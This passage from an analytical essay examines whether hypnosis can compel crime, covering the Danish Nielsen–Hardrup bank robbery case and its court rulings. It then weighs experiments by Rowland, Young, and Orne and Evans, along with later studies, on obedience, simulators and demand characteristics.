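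Nielsen denied causing the robbery. According to Lindblad's podcast, he freely admitted that he had hypnotised Hardrup, but said that he had never used hypnosis to cause a crime and lacked the skill to do so. He conceded moral responsibility because he had told Hardrup that the party needed money, which might have put pressure on him.

The police took seriously the idea that Nielsen still controlled Hardrup. Hardrup claimed that crosses painted around police headquarters put him back into a trance. People did find marks that resembled crosses, but nobody established who had made them. At the trial, officers sat between the two men so that Nielsen could not catch Hardrup's eye and make him say something false.

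### What the Danish courts found

The Medico-Legal Council, which advises the Danish authorities on medical questions, gave the trial court a cautious opinion, which Hurwitz summarises. The council declined to weigh the evidence about Nielsen's influence, which it considered outside its task. It accepted that an abnormal mental state like Hardrup's could in principle have developed under the kind of influence alleged. But it saw no grounds for believing that he was hypnotised when he committed the crimes, and it did not regard a posthypnotic suggestion as established with certainty.

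On 17 July 1954 the jury went further, finding that Nielsen had incited the crimes through various kinds of influence, "including hypnotic influences", and the High Court sentenced him to life imprisonment. Hardrup received a form of indefinite detention reserved for psychopaths. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment on 18 November 1955.

The wording of the verdict shows that Orne was mistaken when he wrote in 1962 that the courts had refused to comment on whether hypnosis was behind the crime, and again in 1972 when he praised the court for having "wisely refused to rule" on it. The summary of the sentence in the Committee of Ministers' *Nielsen against Denmark* (1961) agrees with Hurwitz that Nielsen received life for having planned and instigated the crimes "by various means including hypnosis". Orne also called the case the one documented bank robbery to have followed a posthypnotic suggestion,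 a stronger claim than even the prosecution made.

Still, the verdict supports much less than Reiter's theory claims. The jury found that hypnosis contributed, but not that it was necessary or sufficient. The word "including" leaves open whether its contribution was large or negligible.

The finding weakened further some time after the Supreme Court's judgment, when Hardrup withdrew his statement that Nielsen had influenced him by hypnosis. The Special Court of Revision then had to decide whether to grant a new trial. The prosecutors told the court that they had never argued that Hardrup acted in hypnosis or on a posthypnotic suggestion. They had argued that Nielsen influenced him by suggestion and used hypnosis as a supporting measure.

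In its 1958 decision, the Revision Court distanced itself from the hypnosis finding, observing that apart from Hardrup's own statements there was little direct information about what Nielsen had done when he hypnotised him. It expressly declined to rely on Reiter's opinion. Yet it refused a new trial because it found that the trial court had not misjudged the remaining evidence of Nielsen's complicity. Hurwitz reasonably thought this explanation far too short, since a jury had convicted Nielsen partly on a finding that the Revision Court would no longer support, and no jury ever considered the case without it.

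The Medico-Legal Council seems to have moved in the opposite direction. By some later accounts, it reviewed the file again and stated in December 1956 that Hardrup had suffered from a serious mental disorder connected with another person's influence, and that this influence had involved hypnosis. But even this statement concerns how Hardrup became ill, and he could have fallen ill under Nielsen's influence and still have decided for himself to rob a bank and shoot two men.

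Hardrup's retraction is hard to weigh. He had given three accounts: a spirit made him do it, Nielsen made him do it by hypnosis, and Nielsen had not influenced him by hypnosis. The second account was the most useful to him, since it moved the blame to Nielsen. He gave the third after his sentence was final, when he had less to gain from lying, though loyalty or guilt towards Nielsen could also explain it. Anyone who shared the police's fears could even say that Nielsen was still controlling him. The retraction at least damages Reiter's theory, because Reiter had little evidence that did not come from Hardrup.

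Nielsen took his complaint to Strasbourg. The European Commission of Human Rights threw out part of it and considered whether the Danish authorities had told him in enough detail what he was accused of, and whether he had received a fair hearing. It found unanimously for Denmark on both questions. On 25 October 1961 the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's governing body, decided that there had been no violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. The case never reached the European Court of Human Rights, which some accounts wrongly credit with the decision, because nobody referred it there within the three months allowed. The decision did not endorse the hypnosis theory, because a trial can be fair and still be mistaken about what caused a crime. Both men left custody in 1967.

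### Would the hypnotist go free?

The psychologist John Watkins, who believed that hypnosis could cause crimes, worried that if experts denied this, a hypnotist who got someone to commit a crime for the hypnotist's benefit might escape prosecution. Orne replied in 1972 that such a hypnotist would be an accomplice before and after the fact and as guilty in law as the person who committed the crime, so a court could convict him without settling what hypnosis can do.

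Hurwitz had already made this argument about Danish law. Section 23 of the penal code extends every criminal provision to people who incite the act. Before considering hypnosis, a court would need to know that someone had put the offender under strong pressure, and that pressure would be enough to convict the inciter whether or not it was hypnotic. The Copenhagen case supports his argument, since the Revision Court rejected the hypnosis theory and left Nielsen's life sentence in place.

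Accomplice law does not settle what to do with the person who committed the act. Hurwitz held that nobody is responsible for what he does under hypnotic compulsion, so a court might have to decide whether the defendant had been compelled. He expected judges to avoid that question whenever they could find the defendant insane instead. He also foresaw feigned trances and false accusations. Orne worried about what would happen if courts accepted hypnosis as an excuse. He argued that if people believed a hypnotised person bore no responsibility, hypnotist and subject would both treat hypnosis as permission to act on their worst fantasies, much as belief in witchcraft does real harm in societies that hold it.

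Watkins's worry also remains because incitement by hypnosis can be hard to prove. A prosecutor must show that the hypnotist urged the crime. If the hypnotist did so in private and denies it, and the subject remembers it only under hypnosis, there may be no reliable evidence. Heidelberg may be an example, if Orne was right that the court punished Walter only for larceny and unlicensed practice. Even a court that fully accepted hypnotic coercion would need evidence of what Walter had said.

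### Orne's review of the legal cases

In his 1962 review of the criminal literature, Orne found only three cases documented well enough to discuss. The third, from Germany, involved a shy 25-year-old schoolteacher who lived away from home and whose father had recently died. In 1921 a talkative neighbour thirteen years older began to visit him daily and do him favours. The neighbour's stories made the teacher drowsy, and he later believed that the man had used them to hypnotise him without his knowledge and extract money from him for five years.

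To test his power, the neighbour supposedly gave the teacher a posthypnotic suggestion to shoot himself in the left hand. The teacher shot himself in the left elbow and thought it was an accident. The neighbour then had him file inflated insurance claims for goods the neighbour had stolen from the house, and finally had him confess. A court convicted the teacher. He learned from a prison warder that the neighbour had boasted of hypnotising him, and a Dr Kroner later hypnotised him again and brought back the rest of his memories.

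Orne found this case in some ways the most convincing of the three, because he could think of no satisfying motive for the shooting other than the suggestion. But the teacher had experienced it as an accident, and it may have been one. The claim that he was obeying a suggestion rests on a memory that Kroner recovered by hypnosis, the same kind of evidence that makes Mayer's and Reiter's cases doubtful. The warder's report of the boast is better evidence because it came before Kroner's sessions, but it shows only that the neighbour claimed to have used hypnosis.

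Orne left out a fourth case because the reports were too confused. This was the case of the Sala gang, which committed five murders in and around a small Swedish town between 1930 and 1936. Hurwitz found signs that the gang's leader had a hypnotic influence on its members, but thought one could safely say only that he had influenced them very strongly by suggestion, against a background of religious mysticism.

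Orne thought it significant that all three cases involved a long and intense relationship. Hypnosis is easy to learn, so if it gave a stranger real power over people, criminals should have used it on strangers, and the courts should have seen the results. Some cases may never have come to light, as Hurwitz would answer, but if the technique worked reliably on strangers, at least one clear case would probably have surfaced.

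The review is less effective against a more modest claim, that hypnosis adds something within a close relationship. Years of hypnosis can themselves make two people close, so hypnosis and a close relationship will nearly always appear together. Orne recognised this in 1962, when he wrote that one could not tell whether the hypnosis or the relationship had produced the behaviour. He also allowed that parts of all three cases suggested that hypnosis had increased the hypnotist's control. By 1972 he was saying that the relationship alone was enough to explain what happened, though he offered no new criminal trial to justify the change.

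It is also easy to call a relationship "sufficient to explain" a crime after the event. Many people have domineering friends or lovers and never attack anyone, so an intense relationship predicts murder no better than hypnosis does. If every close tie counts as a complete explanation, no real case could ever count in favour of hypnosis, and Orne had criticised Wells and Erickson for this kind of argument. His better argument is that the relationship is well attested in these cases, while the evidence that hypnosis played a role comes mostly from the testimony of people who had been hypnotised again.

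### What moved Hardrup and the woman in Heidelberg

Hardrup clearly intended to rob the bank. He wanted money for the party and had robbed a bank before. It is less certain that he intended to kill when he walked in, but he had experience of violence. Strand points out in Lindblad's podcast that Hardrup had been in gunfights during the occupation, and finds it strange that people later presented him as an innocent. Strand attributes the robbery to a lifelong search for meaning, which had led Hardrup first to Nazism and then to the party, and thinks mental instability probably played some part.

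The woman in Heidelberg is harder to judge. Orne remarks that it is hardly unusual for a woman and her lover to plot against her husband. An affair would give her a motive of her own, but it fits poorly with the fact that Walter charged her for treatment and passed her round his friends. He may instead have exploited her for so long that she no longer refused him anything, which would not require hypnosis.

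Neither Hardrup nor the Heidelberg woman obviously misunderstood the act. Nobody told Hardrup that the pistol was a toy. Nielsen deceived him, or shared a delusion with him, about why the robbery was right and who was ordering it. The Heidelberg woman probably understood what she was doing, because she made several attempts and had time between them to realise it, unless Walter really could erase each one from her memory.

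Hardrup was an unusually good target when he met Nielsen because he was depressed and had lost the cause he had served. Nielsen, who shared a cell with him, offered him a new one. The psychiatrists disagreed about the diagnosis, but all thought something was seriously wrong with Hardrup by the time of the killings. The Heidelberg woman had only vague complaints when she came to Walter, as far as anyone recorded, although Bürger-Prinz saw a hysterical streak in her conduct.

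Calling Hardrup's case verbal coercion raises another difficulty. X had told him that he would be damned for ever if he disobeyed. Hardrup believed that X could carry out this threat, which to him was worse than death, and fear of it could explain why he obeyed. So words may have been enough to frighten him into the crime, but only because what he had been told over several years had made him believe in the spirit that was threatening him.

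The best evidence that Nielsen's influence mattered is how Hardrup's behaviour changed after they met again. After his release in 1949, Hardrup worked in a factory and lived quietly until he and Nielsen found each other again, and within about two years he had robbed two banks. He probably would not have committed these robberies without Nielsen, but this does not show that he would have refused to commit them without hypnosis. By his own account, he had come to obey Nielsen just as readily when neither of them was in a trance. To separate the effect of the hypnosis from that of the friendship, we would need to know how Hardrup would have responded to the same demands after the same years in the same cell if he had never been hypnotised.

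## The snake and acid experiments

An experimenter can give the same dangerous order to hypnotised people and to people who are awake, and count how many obey, which is a comparison the Copenhagen court could not make. Two psychologists did roughly this in the mid-twentieth century, and later writers often cited their results as evidence that hypnosis can make people risk their own lives or maim someone else.

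L. W. Rowland published the first study in 1939. He put a large, active diamondback rattlesnake in a box with a window and asked deeply hypnotised subjects to reach in and pick it up. He told two of them that it was a coil of rope. One reached for it at once, but an invisible pane of glass stopped the hand. The other came out of hypnosis and refused to continue. Two more subjects, who were not told it was rope, also tried to grasp the snake. Rowland then told two hypnotised subjects that concentrated sulphuric acid was very dangerous and asked them to throw it in an assistant's face, and both did.

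For comparison, he invited 42 people of all ages to the laboratory and asked them to pick up the snake. All but one were badly frightened and would not go near the box, whereas three of the four hypnotised people had reached for the rattlesnake. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only four people in the hypnotised group.

P. C. Young reported a similar study in 1952 with eight deeply hypnotised subjects. Seven carried out suggestions to handle snakes and throw nitric acid, though they recoiled from the tasks when awake. Young tried both plain orders and hypnotic deception about what the subjects were handling, and found little difference between the two methods.

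### What an earnest request tells the subject

Rowland and Young both pressed their hypnotised subjects hard, but neither pressed the waking people in the same way. Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, objected that the difference in obedience could therefore have come from either hypnosis or the manner of asking.

Orne argued that the experimenter's manner matters so much because people judge from it whether an act is safe. Suppose an experimenter hands someone a capsule, says it is deadly poison and tells him to swallow it. If the listener can see that the experimenter means it, he will conclude that the capsule is not poisonous or that there is an antidote, because no responsible scientist poisons his subjects. The more the experimenter insists, the safer the act must seem. Someone who is only asked casually whether he would swallow poison gets no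 such reassurance, so he says no. Orne made this argument in a chapter that grew out of a talk in April 1960. He predicted in the same chapter, before he had any results of his own to report, that people who were wide awake would also handle the snake and the acid if the experimenter made clear that he wanted them to.

Deshere raised much the same objection in *Hypnosis in Interrogation*, an article written for the CIA, which the agency released in 1993. He considered whether interrogators could use hypnosis to get secrets out of unwilling prisoners. He discounted the snake and acid studies because the situations were plainly experimental and the subjects knew the hypnotist was reputable.

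Demand characteristics are the cues from which subjects infer what an experimenter expects, and the experimenter's insistence is one of them. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, also included campus gossip about the research, what the recruiter said and the look of the laboratory. The procedure is also a cue, since even the least perceptive student who takes the same test before and after a treatment realises that the experimenter expects a change.

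Orne thought that most volunteers want the study to succeed and, largely without noticing, try to behave in the way that would make it succeed. Afterwards they often ask whether they have ruined the experiment. He also suspected that the effect can reverse when the hypothesis becomes too obvious, because some subjects then overcompensate in trying to be honest.

His associate Thomas Menaker looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse it. He gave each subject about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions on each, took away the subject's watch and said that he would return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In a second version, a card told subjects to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next, and they still continued for several hours. Many explained afterwards that it must have been a test of endurance. The trials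 were informal, with three or four people in a group, so they show that such obedience is easy to find but don't measure how common it is.

A more careful study suggested that cues alone can produce effects that researchers had credited to a treatment. Orne and Karl Scheibe left people for four hours in a comfortable, well-lit room with iced water and a sandwich. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button within reach, as in experiments on sensory deprivation. The other group had no button and believed they were there only for comparison. Neither group was deprived of sensation, but they differed on 13 of 14 measures in the direction that Orne and Scheibe had predicted from the cues.

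### The Sydney procedure

Between June and August 1960, Orne and Frederick Evans repeated Young's experiment at the University of Sydney. Young had sent them an unpublished description of his apparatus and procedure, and they followed it as closely as they could. Orne was the hypnotist. Evans, then a research student, chose the subjects and acted as the assistant.

Orne hypnotised each subject in one room, then led the subject, eyes closed, to a seat in front of a large wooden box next door. The subject could reach into the box through a window. A sheet of plate glass could slide silently across the window in felt-lined grooves, and hidden lamps lit the inside without reflecting off the glass. Several members of the psychology department failed to see the glass and bruised their knuckles on it. Only one subject later reported having noticed it, on a day when the experimenters had forgotten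 to clean it.

Orne told the subject to expect an irresistible urge to do whatever he said. He began with harmless things, asking the subject to pick up four items one after another and drop each into a bag: a two-shilling coin, a piece of chalk, a live gecko and a small green tree snake.

Then an assistant in long protective gloves put a red-bellied black snake into the box. It was venomous and about 14 inches long, and Orne and Evans believed its bite could kill an untreated person. Orne asked the subject to take the snake carefully round the middle and put it in the bag. The glass was down by then, so anyone who tried to obey hit the glass with his hand.

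In the next task, which involved no trick, Orne poured fuming concentrated nitric acid into a shallow dish and dropped in a halfpenny. The subject watched it dissolve for about a minute. Orne then asked the subject to take the coin out with a bare hand as fast as possible and plunge hand and coin into a basin of lukewarm soapy water.

While Orne washed the subject's hand and blocked the view, the experimenters swapped the acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour in an identical dish. Then they removed a partition inside the box, revealing Evans's face at the far end. Orne told the subject that they were furious with Evans for getting them into this unpleasant situation, and ordered them to throw the acid in his face.

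### Why some subjects only pretended

Testing Orne's prediction required giving the waking subjects the same orders, in the same voice, as the hypnotised ones. This is hard for a hypnotist who knows which subjects are in a trance. Orne (1966), in *Hypnosis, motivation and compliance*, wrote that even when the "lyrics" of the instructions stay constant, the "melody" usually changes. Robert Rosenthal's experiments had already shown that researchers who expect different results can unintentionally produce them.

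Evans picked six volunteers who could enter deep hypnosis and six who had not responded to at least two long attempts to hypnotize them. He told the second six, the simulators, to try to fool an experienced hypnotist into thinking they were hypnotized. Each simulator had watched a good hypnotic subject once but had no other training, and nobody told them that the experiment would involve snakes or acid. Orne saw all twelve without knowing who belonged to which group, so he could not be firmer with the people who were really in a trance.

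If the hypnotised subjects had thrown the acid while the simulators refused, that would have been evidence for the power of hypnosis. If both groups threw it, people will evidently do this awake in a laboratory, and the hypnotised group's obedience needed no special explanation. The design cannot show whether the simulators obeyed for the same reasons as the hypnotised subjects.

Simulators, unlike ordinary subjects, are also motivated to please one experimenter by deceiving another. Orne and Evans therefore added a group of six who knew they were a waking comparison group, and gave them the same firm orders. They also ran two more waking groups. With one, Orne imitated Rowland's approach by stressing the danger and putting the request more as a question, in a way that led people to expect to refuse. The other group skipped the coin, the chalk and the harmless reptiles, in case these had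 gradually led people towards the dangerous tasks.

### Who obeyed

The table gives the number in each group who tried to carry out each act.

| Group | How Orne asked | Grasp the venomous snake | Take the coin from the acid | Throw the "acid" at Evans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised (6) | Firm orders | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Simulators (6) | Firm orders, without knowing who was pretending | 6 | 6 | 6 |
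| Awake, obedience expected (6) | Firm orders | at least 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Awake, refusal expected (6) | A question, then some pressure | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Awake, no harmless tasks first (6) | Inconsistently | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hypnotised subjects asked again awake the next day (5) | A request, with refusal acceptable | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Faculty members (number not reported) | Informally, then with pressure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

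The hypnotised subjects behaved much as Young's had. The sixth, a woman, became so upset at the sight of the gecko, a harmless lizard, that Orne never went on to the venomous snake. She therefore did not refuse a dangerous order, but deep hypnosis did not overcome her distress at the lizard. She was one of two people in that group who had little previous contact with the experimenters, and Orne and Evans thought that this weaker relationship might have played a part.

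The six simulators, who had never been hypnotised, obeyed every order and did everything the hypnotised subjects had done. The earlier results therefore gave no reason to think that hypnosis had been responsible. Without this comparison, the retest would have looked like strong support for Young, because most of the people who had thrown acid under hypnosis declined to do so the next day.

Evans noticed some differences in style. The simulators seemed more hesitant about the snake and clumsier at getting the coin out, but more violent with the acid. Some threw the dish as well as the liquid, while some of the hypnotised subjects threw so weakly that they missed him. But Evans knew who was in which group, so these impressions may reflect what he expected to see.

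### How far the experimenter's manner decided the result

Orne expected six waking students to obey. Five of them put a hand in the acid, and five threw what they had seen as acid at Evans. He expected another six to refuse, and one student in that group performed each act. Orne and Evans concluded that an experimenter could virtually decide the outcome in advance by choosing which expectation to convey.

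Their numbers support a weaker claim. If manner made no difference, groups of this size would still split as lopsidedly as five against one about 8% of the time. Manner also seems to have mattered less for the snake, since three of the students Orne expected to refuse tried to pick it up. The groups differed in other ways too. Only the students who got the firm orders knew that the study involved hypnosis.

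Orne also departed from his script, and Evans's notes often recorded him pressing people harder than he should have in the groups that were supposed to refuse. Orne had predicted that waking people would obey, so his own theory of demand characteristics would lead one to expect this kind of slip. He and Evans also suggested that the extra obedience might have arisen because Sydney students in 1960 were more used to psychological experiments than Tulsa students had been in 1939.

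Orne and Evans had different ideas about the purpose of the group without the harmless warm-up. Orne treated some of its members as people who should refuse and others as people who should obey, and neither man noticed the confusion until the study was over. They reported the group's results only for completeness, so it is still unclear how much the gradual approach, from a coin to a gecko to a venomous snake, helped to produce obedience in the other groups.

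None of these problems affects the comparison between hypnotised subjects and simulators, because Orne did not know which of them he was pressing.

The faculty members are the closest match to Rowland's 42 visitors. They refused even to take the coin out of the acid, which Orne and Evans considered the least objectionable of the three tasks, and they kept refusing under pressure. Orne and Evans thought this was because their colleagues were not taking part in a formal experiment and did not have a subject's relationship to an experimenter. A colleague has not agreed to follow instructions and can laugh off a strange request. This suggests that Rowland's visitors refused because of their role and the way he asked them, and that many of them might have reached for the snake if they had been recruited as subjects and firmly ordered to do it.

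### Why the subjects felt safe

Nearly everyone who obeyed said in interviews afterwards that the tasks were unpleasant, even frightening, but that they had felt sure no one would come to harm. They assumed responsible scientists must have taken precautions. Some thought someone had milked the snake of its venom or removed its fangs. Some doubted that the acid was acid, even as they put a hand in it. Others thought Evans could duck, or the glass would be back in place, or he would plunge into a nearby tub of water. One decided that Evans was not there and that his face was an illusion made with mirrors.

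Many of these guesses were wrong, but the general belief behind them was right. The setting provided a legitimising context, which changed the meaning of the order and made throwing acid in a man's face a strange but permitted part of someone's research. The subjects knew that the act would normally be dangerous, but most believed that this time it was not. They resemble the woman with the rubber daggers at the Salpêtrière far more than they resemble Bompard or Hardrup, who knew that their victims had no such protection.

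The interviews deserve some suspicion, because a student who had just thrown what he took for acid at another person would have good reason to say, and perhaps to believe, that he knew it was harmless. Orne, who had given the orders, and Evans, who had watched, did the interviewing. Orne himself advised using an interviewer who had not seen how the subject behaved, because an interview has demand characteristics too. Still, the students' behaviour fits what they said, and it would be much stranger if 11 of 12 volunteers had really been willing to blind a research student.

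One finding does not fit this explanation well. After the retest, Orne and Evans lifted the hypnotised subjects' amnesia and asked them to compare the two days. The subjects said that under hypnosis they had felt more passive and less disturbed, and had not been much concerned about the consequences or what safeguards existed. So the waking subjects may have obeyed because they had worked out that they were safe, and the hypnotised ones because they had stopped wondering whether they were. If so, both would reach for the snake in a laboratory with safeguards, but only a person who still considered the danger would hold back where there were none.

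Nobody could test this possibility with the Sydney apparatus. The evidence is also thin, since it consists of five people's recollections of a trance, and people commonly expect hypnosis to make them passive. But those recollections are the study's best reason to think that equal obedience might hide a real difference.

### What groups of six can show

Orne and Evans did not run statistical tests, and they argued that the size of the groups did not matter for their purpose. They were right insofar as they wanted to refute the claim that people do these things only under hypnosis, which Young's results seemed to show. Six waking people doing them were more than enough to refute it.

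Small groups are much less use for showing that hypnosis adds nothing. For that one needs the true rates of obedience, meaning the rates in a very large number of similar people, and six people pin these down poorly. An exact 95% interval keeps every true rate under which the observed count would not be too surprising. For the simulators, who all obeyed, the lowest such rate p is the one at which six out of six would happen 2.5% of the time:

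p⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.54

The interval for the simulators therefore runs from about 54% to 100%. For the hypnotised group, the lowest rate is the one at which five or more out of six would happen 2.5% of the time, and the highest is the one at which five or fewer would:

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.36

1 − p⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.996

That interval runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. (Leaving out the woman who never reached the dangerous tasks makes it five out of five, with an interval from about 48% to 100%.)

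Five of the six hypnotised people obeyed, as did all six simulators, so the observed added risk from hypnosis is −17 percentage points. At the extremes of the two intervals, the true figure could be anything from about +45 to −64 points. The two groups are unlikely to have been at opposite extremes at once, but an experiment like this one could easily miss a substantial effect. If 95% of hypnotised people and 70% of simulators would obey, a difference of 25 points, all six simulators would still obey about 12% of the time.

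Evans also did not assign people to the groups at random, a problem that larger groups would not have solved. He used people who could not be hypnotised as simulators, and they may differ from hypnotisable people in other ways. Orne's 1966 paper collected evidence that they do. Before one electric-shock experiment, Ronald Shor asked people to choose the strongest shock they would tolerate, and the poor hypnotic subjects chose higher levels than the good ones. Poor subjects also tended to arrive early for Orne's sessions, and good subjects late.

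If people who resist hypnosis are unusually dutiful in laboratories, the simulators' perfect record is weak evidence of what the hypnotisable students would have done awake. The only other evidence is the retest, in which two of the five tried to grasp the snake and throw the acid, but Orne had asked them in a way that made refusal easy. No one made the most important comparison, which was to give these five people the same firm orders while they were awake.

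Orne had described a design that would have come closer. One experimenter would urge waking people to do unacceptable things and note which ones they refused. A second, convinced that hypnosis can compel anyone, would then try to get the same people to do the refused acts under hypnosis. A third, equally convinced that persuasion works just as well, would try without hypnosis, and the order of the last two would vary from person to person. Simulators would go through the same procedure. Orne thought the plan almost impossible to carry out, because the first experimenter would need acts that people refuse to perform in a laboratory but that a scientist may ethically request.

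### Too much obedience to measure

The Sydney tasks could not show whether hypnosis increases obedience. When every waking subject obeys, hypnosis cannot raise the rate, however powerful it may be. An experimenter can detect its effect only with an act that most people refuse when awake, and Orne had not found one. He wrote in 1966 that any act subjects might refuse was well beyond what an experimenter could risk requesting.

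One way to avoid this problem is to measure effort, which has no obvious ceiling. P. London and M. Fuhrer told both very good and very poor hypnotic subjects that they were hypnotisable enough for the study, put all of them through the same relaxing induction and gave them a physical task. The good subjects did no better than the poor ones, and if anything did worse, although they should have done better if hypnosis made people more eager to comply. Evans and Orne repeated the work in detail and found no difference. Orne also asked people to post a card to his laboratory every day, and the number they sent was essentially unrelated to how deeply he had been able to hypnotise them.

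These results count against the idea that hypnotisable people become generally obedient to their hypnotist. They are less informative about crime. Someone who will not hold up a weight any longer for a hypnotist might still do something he thinks wrong if the hypnotist changes his beliefs about it. Gilles de la Tourette used this method when he lied to Wittman about Mr G.

Orne and Evans stated that their study allowed no conclusions about using hypnosis to produce antisocial behaviour. Orne repeated the caution in 1966, when he allowed that hypnosis might still widen the range of things people are willing to do. In 1972 he was less careful. He wrote that testing antisocial acts in a setting that subjects recognise as an experiment was all but meaningless, yet in the same article he said that the scientific evidence and the legal cases indicated that hypnosis cannot compel people to do what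 they find repugnant. The Sydney results cannot support that second statement, because they come from just such a setting. Orne (1980), in *On the construct of hypnosis*, was more accurate in writing that there was no evidence that hypnosis increases the hypnotist's control over behaviour.

The experiment gives much better evidence of how far people will go without hypnosis. Ordinary students put their bare hands into fuming nitric acid because a visiting scientist told them to. They were safe only because Orne and Evans had taken precautions, which the students had no way of checking. In a footnote to the 1972 article, Orne accepted that an unscrupulous person could use the pretext of an experiment to get people to harm themselves or others. He regarded this as ordinary trickery, which it is, but it would need only words and a convincing laboratory. If the second dish had still held acid,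 several students would have thrown it in Evans's face, fully believing that he would be all right.

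## Experiments with theft, assault and other forbidden acts

The students in Sydney threw what they believed was acid because they trusted the experimenters to protect the man in front of them. Other researchers asked hypnotised people to do things that were forbidden rather than dangerous, such as stealing money, revealing a military secret or hitting an officer. These researchers disagreed about whether hypnotised people can refuse such requests.

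### The stolen dollar

The earliest of these crimes were petty. Between 1937 and 1942, J. Haupt, Milton Erickson, W. R. Wells and Margaret Brenman asked hypnotised subjects, for example, to take a dollar bill, pick up someone else's wallet or tear up supposedly important notes. Orne, who reviewed the studies, noticed that the experimenters had left the items lying about so conveniently that the scenes looked staged.

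*Hypnosis and Criminal Behavior* (Murray, 1965) describes Erickson's 1939 experiments. Erickson thought that hypnotised people try to be good subjects and do whatever they believe the experimenter wants, so he refused to take responsibility for what they did and made it clear that he would not be displeased if they said no. Many said no, even to requests they later accepted when awake, and some retaliated against him for asking. He concluded that hypnotised people keep "a full capacity and ability for self protection".

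If these results are right, hypnosis lowered the risk, because people did less of what Erickson asked under hypnosis than they did awake. But Orne thought Erickson had conveyed to his subjects that he expected them to refuse. Telling people they may refuse removes some of the pressure to obey, but it also hints that the experimenter expects them to refuse.

Wells reported the opposite in 1941. According to Deshere, Wells gave a subject a posthypnotic suggestion to steal a dollar bill from the hypnotist's coat. The subject took it, seemed unaware of having done so and vehemently denied the theft. Wells argued that one success was enough to show that a hypnotist could produce a crime, and that other people's failures proved little.

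He is right that one real case is enough to show that something is possible. But the money was in the hypnotist's coat, and taking a man's dollar on his instructions is hardly theft. Orne pointed out that even if the money had belonged to someone else, the subject could have assumed that a reputable researcher would pay it back.

Brenman first described an act to her subjects as antisocial, then used hypnosis to create an imaginary situation in which the same act was acceptable. According to Murray, W. Lyon found in 1954 that college students committed antisocial acts much more readily when the hypnotist helped them justify the act than when he simply ordered it. Yet Wells had succeeded with plain orders. Orne suspected that the wording mattered less than whether the experimenter seemed to want the act done. A hypnotist who invents an elaborate excuse clearly wants it done, while one who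 gives a bare order may sound as if he expects a refusal.

Researchers also disagreed about whether hypnotised people can resist harmless suggestions. In the 1920s P. C. Young asked people to choose one item from his list of suggestions and resist it once they were hypnotised. They succeeded, even in deep trance. When Wells repeated the experiment, none of his subjects could resist. John Watkins offered a woman money to resist, and she failed too. Orne attributed these contradictions to the cues each hypnotist gave about what he expected.

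### Offences in the army

Watkins carried out bolder experiments as an army officer and published them in 1947. He told a hypnotised soldier that the officer in front of him was Japanese. The soldier attacked, and several people had to hold him back. Watkins also persuaded a hypnotised member of the Women's Army Corps to reveal information classified as secret, though she had earlier told him she would not.

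Unlike taking a dollar in a laboratory, these acts broke rules that the army enforced. But Orne did not think the subjects were in real danger of punishment. Watkins was an officer, and the woman's superior was in the room. The people standing by to restrain the soldier also made it safe for him to attack convincingly. Orne added that a soldier might enjoy hitting an officer with such a good excuse.

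The woman's case is more interesting because she had said in advance that she would not reveal the secret. But saying so is different from refusing when an officer insists, and she may have taken her superior's presence as permission. To test whether hypnosis made the difference, Watkins would have needed to press her just as hard, in front of the same superior, while she was awake.

J. M. Schneck accidentally caused a hypnotised soldier to commit a military offence. He told the soldier to report to him the next day, and the soldier left his duty to do so. Because Schneck had not intended this, the soldier could not have been trying to please him by committing an offence. But Orne noted that army rules also required soldiers to follow a medical officer's instructions. The soldier could reasonably expect Schneck to protect him from punishment, which Schneck did.

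### Acts that a laboratory could not easily excuse

One experiment had a single subject, a lawyer who had volunteered for research on the legal implications of hypnosis. M. V. Kline reported in 1958 that hypnotists had induced the lawyer to commit a crime several times, but kept the details vague to protect everyone involved. Orne later wrote that the lawyer had exposed himself in what appeared to be a public place. The police had helped arrange the scene and keep the public away, presumably without the lawyer's knowledge.

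Five hypnotists took part. One could not get the lawyer to do it and left the study because of his strong feelings about it. Of the other four, only the one who already had a relationship with the lawyer succeeded with a direct suggestion. The other three had to use indirect suggestions. If deep hypnosis alone could force a man to obey, the lawyer should have obeyed direct suggestions from all five.

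About six months later, Kline's team lifted the lawyer's amnesia, and he was not unduly upset to learn what he had done. That surprised Orne, who suggested the act may have been more acceptable to the lawyer than one would assume. The lawyer also knew the research was about hypnosis and the law, so he may have guessed someone would protect him. Nobody tested whether he would have done it without hypnosis. Orne called the case striking anecdotal evidence but not proof.

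In the 1970s, Coe, Kobayashi and Howard staged a heroin sale. A hidden sheet of glass can't make selling heroin safe, so a subject who believed the deal was real had reason to fear arrest and to worry about the buyer. But a subject who suspected that the researchers had arranged the sale could assume that the drug was fake and that there was no danger.

Levitt and colleagues tested acts that people would find objectionable, rather than criminal or dangerous ones. They asked hypnotised people and simulators to cut up an American flag and mutilate a Bible. These acts avoid one weakness of the acid experiments, because a subject who cuts up a flag really damages it, whatever precautions the experimenter has taken.

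In one report, a quarter of all subjects refused at least one of the acts. In another, which covered two experiments, 14% of the hypnotised subjects and 16% of the simulators refused to cut the flag, while 33% of the hypnotised subjects and 20% of the simulators refused to damage the Bible. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

This left more room for an effect than the Sydney tasks had. But 84% of the simulators cut the flag, so hypnosis could have added at most 16 percentage points. Some people may also have no moral objection to the acts. Someone with no religious belief may not mind tearing up a Bible, so their doing it under hypnosis would be little evidence that hypnosis can overcome a moral objection. A researcher could make the test harder by choosing devout people who had already refused under pressure.

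Levitt and colleagues interpreted their results differently in two reports. In one they concluded that hypnosis probably cannot be used generally to coerce people, and in the other they drew no conclusion about its power. The second position is safer, because cutting a flag is different from harming a person and most of the subjects were willing to cut it anyway.

Heap (2025), in *Hypnosis and Will*, reviews the experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, which also included slander, theft and homosexual advances. He does not think they were very good, but he stresses that people pretending to be hypnotised were as likely to obey as people who really were hypnotised.

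### What would count against each side

None of these results would have settled the old dispute between Erickson and Wells. Erickson could have said that Kline's lawyer secretly wanted to expose himself, and Wells could have blamed the hypnotist whom the lawyer disobeyed.

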